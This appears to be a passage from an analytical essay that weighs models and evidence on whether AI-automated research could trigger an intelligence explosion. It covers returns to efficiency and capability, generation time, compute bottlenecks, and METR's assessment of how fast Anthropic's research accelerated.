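where *L* is the human labour, *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. With his main value for σ, 0.61, the company can do at most about 370 times as much research as its people could alone. More efficient AI can't raise that ceiling. Only automating more tasks can.

Now suppose AI can do 99% of the tasks, but the chips can run only ten times as much AI labour as the company has human labour. The ceiling from the remaining human tasks is now over 130,000, but this makes no difference because the company's total labour is only eleven times what it was. If AI learned to do the last 1%, the company would just spread the same labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since such gains are the only way to get more AI workers out of fixed hardware.

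For an explosion, both ceilings have to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = *g*<sub>efficiency</sub> / *g*<sub>research</sub>

capability returns = *g*<sub>tasks</sub> / [(1 − σ) · *g*<sub>research</sub>]

*g*<sub>efficiency</sub> is the growth rate of efficiency, *g*<sub>research</sub> is the growth rate of research input, and *g*<sub>tasks</sub> is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. All three are in natural logarithms per year. The first ratio is *r* applied to the cost of running AI. If AI could do every task, the second condition would disappear, and the first alone would determine whether self-improvement sustains itself.

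Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in logarithms) and that the number of research staff at leading companies grows 2.4-fold (0.86). The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Using the human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work that only humans can do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to hardware. On fixed hardware, the share of work that only humans can do would then fall by about 69% a year. That gives capability returns of 3.45,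 more than three times the rate required.

To allow for the uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the inputs.

| | Estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion in 49% of the simulations. Only capability does in 37%, only efficiency does in 7%, and neither does in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier constraint, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

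The efficiency figure could easily be wrong, though. Half of its weight comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, which implies growth of 1.17 a year. The rest comes from three estimates of training efficiency, the lowest of which is only 0.09 because it counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale. The returns would be 1.36 using the price figure alone and 0.1 using the lowest estimate alone. They also depend on the other half of the ratio, research input. If experiment compute counts as an input alongside staff, research input grows by about 1.15 a year, and the returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than everything else in the model combined.

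The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which a lot of research lacks, and only 15 of the 96 take a person more than four hours. The method also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Choosing between two research proposals presumably takes an expert much less than a day, yet the best model did only a little better than guessing at this on Anthropic's TASTE test. If some short tasks are hard for AI for reasons unrelated to their length, a longer time horizon won't mean that AI can do them.

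### Why efficiency is not the same as capacity

Tadepalli's result assumes fixed hardware, and both of his conditions concern software, so it does not show that capacity is a tighter bottleneck than quality.

His definition of efficiency also includes doing a task better. If a new model writes better code than the old one with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency. So does becoming better than any human at choosing research directions. Under his definitions, capability rises only when AI can do something it couldn't do before. A breakthrough in learning could raise both efficiency and capability.

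Tadepalli still assumes that quantity can make up for quality within each task. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, and it seems reasonable for writing routine code. But the problem with the first-year students returns when the task is choosing what to work on, because the assumption implies that enough mediocre choices equal one excellent choice. His model therefore can't represent an explosion that comes mainly from superhuman judgment.

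The model includes only inference compute, not the compute used for training and experiments. A company could meet both conditions and still have AIs waiting for chips. Someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck can therefore accept all of Tadepalli's estimates without expecting an explosion.

### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links. More research produces better methods, better methods produce more capable AI, and more capable AI does more research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and progress accelerates without outside help if that product is above 1. A strong link can therefore make up for a weak one, whereas in Tadepalli's model fast progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in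 efficiency.

They set the first link at about 1 because research input and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. With these estimates, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the time Claude's score had risen 16 points, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. The product of the three links is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to become 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with five to ten times as strong on Naam's estimate.

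But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain works out to only 4.4% per point, so the loop would have to become about 3.5 times as strong to sustain itself.

An average over 16 points also hides any change along the way. Suppose the first eight points made engineers a third more productive and the last eight tripled their productivity. The overall gain would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have raised productivity by about 15%, so the loop would already have reached the threshold. There is some reason to expect this pattern. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, though this measures how much OpenAI uses its models rather than how much more it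 gets done.

If the loop starts to sustain itself, it may do so only for some abilities. It requires AIs to get better at finding improved algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues say takes narrow abilities. The broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy may not keep up. AIs might keep getting better at speeding up training code, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that nobody can score. Reed has a similar worry about AIs that excel mainly at the tests in their datacentre.

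An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. As AIs make that step more efficient, the same hardware can train better AIs, and progress speeds up. But even if that step eventually needed no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and the other step would limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

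METR found something similar when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents made their first improvements cheaply, but more or less stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars. The human contributors' work cost about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so this is suggestive at best.

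If hardware isn't fixed, a company can also sell better models and use the revenue to buy more chips. This could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Whether growing compute has inflated *r*

Estimates of *r* depend on how fast software has improved, and some of that improvement needed bigger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' experiments to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in training compute. With compute growing as it actually did, methods became 21,400 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had been held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, they would have become only 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months.

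If research input is the same in both cases, the correction cuts *r* roughly in half. An *r* of 1.5 falls to about 0.75, so progress slows down instead of exploding. Even the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, without which progress at a fixed scale would have been much slower still.

Davidson thinks the bias is small if companies compare their methods every few months. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency.

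On fixed hardware, the company couldn't have tripled its training run. To measure the gain from the new methods without that extra computation, it should test them in a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match the result, the true gain is 2.5-fold, and the company overstated it by a third.

In this example, the correction would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1. But a company that makes the comparison every three months credits each new method with only three months' growth in compute. The overstatement then shrinks from a third to roughly 7%, and an *r* of 1.2 stays above 1.1 after the correction.

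But outsiders don't have those measurements, and most published estimates of *r* come from data covering several years or more, where the bias can be much larger. So his reply supports an estimate of *r* that only an AI company could make.

It also deals only with the credit a method gains after its discovery. Some methods might never have been discovered on smaller computers. Eth and Davidson raised this possibility themselves in 2025. Each time training runs grew, researchers may have picked the easiest ideas that worked at the new scale, and on fixed hardware there would be no new scale to explore.

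Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. Suppose a model's ability is its training compute multiplied by the smaller of that compute and the quality of its methods. With 10 units of each, ability is 100. If AIs improve the methods from 10 units to 1,000 but compute stays at 10, ability is still 100, even though the new methods would raise ability on a bigger computer.

They also point out that researchers may have found so many methods for large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With compute fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that use their existing compute better, as academics with small budgets already do. Progress at 10<sup>18</sup> operations may have been slow partly because researchers put little effort into that scale.

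The size of the largest computers when the explosion starts could matter too. Forethought suggests that each new scale may open up new methods to discover. If companies built enough hardware for training runs of 10<sup>32</sup> operations before AIs took over the research, the AIs might find many ideas that nobody could have used at 10<sup>27</sup>. If algorithms depend on scale in this way, an explosion would be less likely on today's hardware and more likely after a much larger build-out.

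### The time each generation takes

A better training method doesn't produce a better AI researcher until the company has trained a new model with it, a delay left out of the analysis so far. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, written for Forethought, Toby Ord calls the time for one full cycle of the loop the generation time.

Suppose a company spends twelve months designing a new model and two months training it. If AIs make the design work ten times faster, a generation takes 3.2 months instead of 14. If they make it a hundred times faster, it takes 2.1 months. Even if design were instant, training would still take two months, so the company couldn't produce more than six generations a year, though each might be a much bigger improvement.

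Ord shows that efficiency can't become infinite by any particular date if each generation takes at least some minimum time, because only a limited number of generations fit in before that date and each adds a limited amount. In the usual models, efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date if its rate of increase is proportional to a power of efficiency greater than one. With a minimum generation time, efficiency stays finite, but its percentage growth rate can still keep rising. If an AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, its growth eventually overtakes any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

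For progress to become infinite in a finite time, generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, who imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, speed has doubled infinitely many times. The improvements don't have to get bigger, because all the acceleration comes from the shorter delays.

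Eth and Davidson had thought that AIs could shorten the delay. Suppose training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use part of that gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to train the next model with ten times the effective compute. If it did this in every generation, training time would keep falling. But any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the next model. Ord also expects generation time to reach a floor eventually.

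Some improvements need no new training. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in minutes and try the result immediately. Ord doubts that this can improve the AI much while the model itself stays the same, because these changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

He finds it plausible that progress would start at today's pace and speed up as AIs shortened each generation. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some limit. That could still be dangerous. If AI made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI development every year.

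Ord's argument also implies that measuring *r* can teach us only so much. A value above 1 over a few months is some evidence that an explosion is under way, but the returns could fall in the next few months. A value below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion, because the returns could rise. Small errors matter most near the threshold of 1, and Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07. Generation time should be much easier to measure than *r*, since a company knows when its training runs start and finish. Ord suggests requiring companies to report it, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

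## What AI companies' own research shows

By 2026 the leading AI companies had partly automated their own research, so they could observe what slowed it instead of inferring this from old models. They keep most of what they observe secret. The best outside account comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying its internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

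### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

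The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one. The calculation includes models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from the released models alone that scores jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept rising at the same pace.

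Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the estimate also depends on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison.

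METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

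Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

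### More ideas to test, more chips to test them

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The extra experiments need chips, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half once we count those chips.

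He starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of software progress equals labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, progress becomes 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or 2.1, times as fast. An extra chip also becomes worth 2.1 times as much, because more good ideas are waiting to be tested, so a company that buys chips until the last one only just pays for itself will buy more. If chips cost the same as before and progress is worth the same, the company will stop when it has four times as many chips, and progress will be 4<sup>0.55</sup> × 4<sup>0.45</sup> = 4 times as fast.

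Since labour and compute have both grown fourfold, their contributions are proportional to their exponents, 55 to 45. Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in this ratio, attributing 44% of the acceleration directly to AI and 36% to the extra compute. The other 20% still comes from factors such as hiring.

METR's findings are compatible with this. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli is talking about experiment compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may not be evidence against a chip shortage, because a company that can keep buying chips may never notice one, even if its research would slow badly without the purchases.

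The split depends on chip prices staying the same, which they may not. A company that wants more compute for experiments has to find more chips or take some from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli accepts this. By Tadepalli's figures, AI's share reaches 80% only if each doubling of compute makes the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive. In the example above, the company would then buy only 1.5 times as much compute instead of four times. A price rise that steep seems unlikely over a year, but a smaller one would still increase AI's share.

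A bigger problem is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic's compute for experiments was presumably already growing before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up after that. By You's estimate, Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. If spending on experiments grew at that rate before and after October 2025, hardware supported the pace but doesn't explain why it doubled. The total doesn't show whether spending on experiments grew that steadily, because it includes the cost of serving customers.

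### Who gets the credit for the chips

Suppose Tadepalli is right that Anthropic bought a lot of compute because AI had made compute more useful. We could credit the resulting progress either to AI, because it was the reason for the purchase, or to the hardware. The table shows the speed of research in this example, calculated with the same formula.

| | Old compute | Four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
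| Researchers without AI | 1 | 1.9 |
| Researchers with AI | 2.1 | 4 |

If the researchers lost their AI, the company would have no reason to keep the extra chips, and its speed would eventually fall from 4 to 1. By that measure, AI accounts for the entire speedup. If the company kept the AI but lost the extra chips, its speed would fall from 4 to 2.1, so the chips account for nearly half of its speed.

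When predicting what a company will do if it can buy as many chips as it likes, it makes sense to credit AI with the gains from those chips. AI probably helped to pay for them too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that more revenue means more money for compute, and that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. But in a software intelligence explosion, the hardware is fixed by definition, so only the 2.1 is available. If Tadepalli's account is roughly right, METR's 80% therefore overstates what AI would have achieved on the chips Anthropic already had. Tadepalli also concludes that governments wanting to slow AI progress have more reason to restrict research compute.

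The question also affects Anthropic's safety policy, under which progress has "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached this threshold. But if METR's figure of 1.9 is right, AI's direct contribution under Tadepalli's split would have raised the pace to only about 1.4 times the old one, or 1.7 if AI also gets credit for the chips. A company could therefore delay reaching its own threshold by counting the chips as compute. That seems a poor reason to be less cautious, because the models improve just as fast either way.

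### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a July note, METR adds that researchers may be producing code that contributes nothing to research, for example because they enjoy having an AI write it.

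Even when AI writes useful code, it saves only the time people used to spend coding. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which people spend four writing code, two deciding what to try, and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those four weeks shrink to half a week and the project takes 6.5 weeks, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast. With instant coding, it would be about 1.7 times as fast.

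In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) estimated in April that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and researchers also need compute for experiments. Better methods account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

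The gain shrinks quickly. Suppose the faster engineering makes research labour as a whole 1.45 times as productive. With the same experiment compute, methods improve 1.45<sup>0.55</sup> = 1.23 times as fast. If methods account for 70% of progress and the rest continues at its old pace, overall progress is 0.7 × 1.23 + 0.3 = 1.16 times as fast.

METR's result in November was much higher than this. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. By the same calculation run backwards, if AI alone doubled the pace at Anthropic, methods would have to improve 2.4 times as fast. Without extra compute, the company's researchers would have to be five times as productive to achieve that.

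Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates under slightly different assumptions that researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress. She thinks the figure today may be nearer ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, they would at first need to be only 2.4 times as productive to double the pace. His argument therefore makes METR's headline figure easier to believe, even though it attributes less of the speed-up to AI.

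Cotra notes that a factor of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji.

Greenblatt explains why such answers tend to be too high. People estimate how long their current work would take without AI, but AI has also changed what they work on. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 hours a week on important code. Now she spends 20 hours on it and 20 hours supervising an AI that builds charts and tools that would have taken her 200 hours by hand. Without AI, this week's work would take her 220 hours, so she reports that she is 5.5 times as fast. But she would never have spent 200 hours on those charts and tools. If they are worth as much to the company as 30 hours of important code, she has done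 50 hours' worth of work in 40, and AI has made her 1.25 times as productive.

Greenblatt prefers to measure the gain from AI tools by how much faster people would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, before they would give the tools up. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he doubts that Anthropic's staff were four times as productive by that measure. The fourfold figure was the median answer in Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff. The poll asked about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should avoid some of the bias in the example, but Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR had also found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, partly because so few people took part and partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

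### How much of the research AI can do

Researchers' speed depends on how much of their work they can hand over completely to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an estimate of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

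Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude then researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy chose the rating.

Having Claude rate Claude lets the study cover thousands of tasks, but both copies may overlook the same things. If Claude tends to miss decisions that people make in conversation and never write down, the copy researching the tasks will leave them out and the copy rating them won't notice the omission. Anthropic could test this by asking the people who did a random sample of the tasks to rate them too. The rise from 1% to 26% may also make progress look more sudden than it was. If Claude's part in many similar tasks grew gradually, they could all have reached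 the threshold for "leads" within a few months.

Even taken at face value, the 26% figure suggests only a modest speedup. If those tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and now take none, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so staff would work 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks on which people and Claude still work together.

Anthropic also published how it divided its research compute in one week of July. AI-driven research used about 12% and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The 12% comes from a different month than the 26%, and the two figures may be based on different definitions of AI's role. Still, the gap suggests that AI-led tasks tend to need less compute than the rest, and that people still direct most of the experiments that use a lot of compute.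 METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits compute between safety and other research, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at the coding tasks its staff give it. A separate copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before.

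More inference compute could allow more attempts at the tasks that Claude fails. An agent with a 25% chance of success has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a system will probably misunderstand it every time. Somebody also has to identify the attempt that worked. Where extra attempts don't help, the bottleneck is the agent's ability rather than a lack of compute.

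Failures matter more when an agent has to complete several tasks in a row. If each task in a chain of five has a 76% chance of success, the agent completes the whole chain only 25% of the time. Even at 90% per task, it completes the chain 59% of the time. People can keep a project going by correcting each failure, but then the company can run only as many projects as those people have time for.

Claude's ability also varies a lot with the kind of work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best model made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task suits AI well because the goal and the score are fixed in advance.

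In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision for about $18,000, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic thinks the main thing AI still lacks is judgment about goals. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs that it soon might.

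AI agents' ability still limits how much of the work people can hand over to them, while compute may limit how much people gain from the work already handed over. More compute can also improve ability, so an agent that lacks the skill for a task today might succeed next year because its maker bought more chips.

### What the companies could publish

Anthropic could test Tadepalli's argument by publishing the growth rates of its experiment compute before and after October 2025, without revealing the amounts. If the two rates were the same, the 36% he attributes to extra compute must have another cause. If the second was much higher, he is probably right that hardware contributed a lot.

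It would also help to know how long experiments wait for chips once the code is written, and how much a team would give up to skip the queue. If the wait grows as AI does more of the coding, compute is becoming the bottleneck. If chips sit idle while researchers decide what to test next or fix an agent's mistakes, judgment and reliability are scarcer than compute. A short queue alone is weak evidence that compute is plentiful, because the company may be keeping it short by buying chips as fast as it can.

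A company could take a fixed set of tasks that agents often fail and test two changes separately. It could give the same model ten times as much inference compute, or give the tasks to a newer model with the original amount. If more compute alone raised the success rate from 25% to 70%, running more agents for longer would automate much of that work. If only the newer model did better, the company would need better models first, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the improvement came from scale or method unless the company published how it trained them. The set has to stay fixed because researchers learn which tasks agents can handle and stop giving them the others, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve.

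Companies will hesitate to publish much of this while they compete. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could collect all of these figures, but METR has already seen this kind of evidence, and Anthropic did not let it publish most of what mattered.
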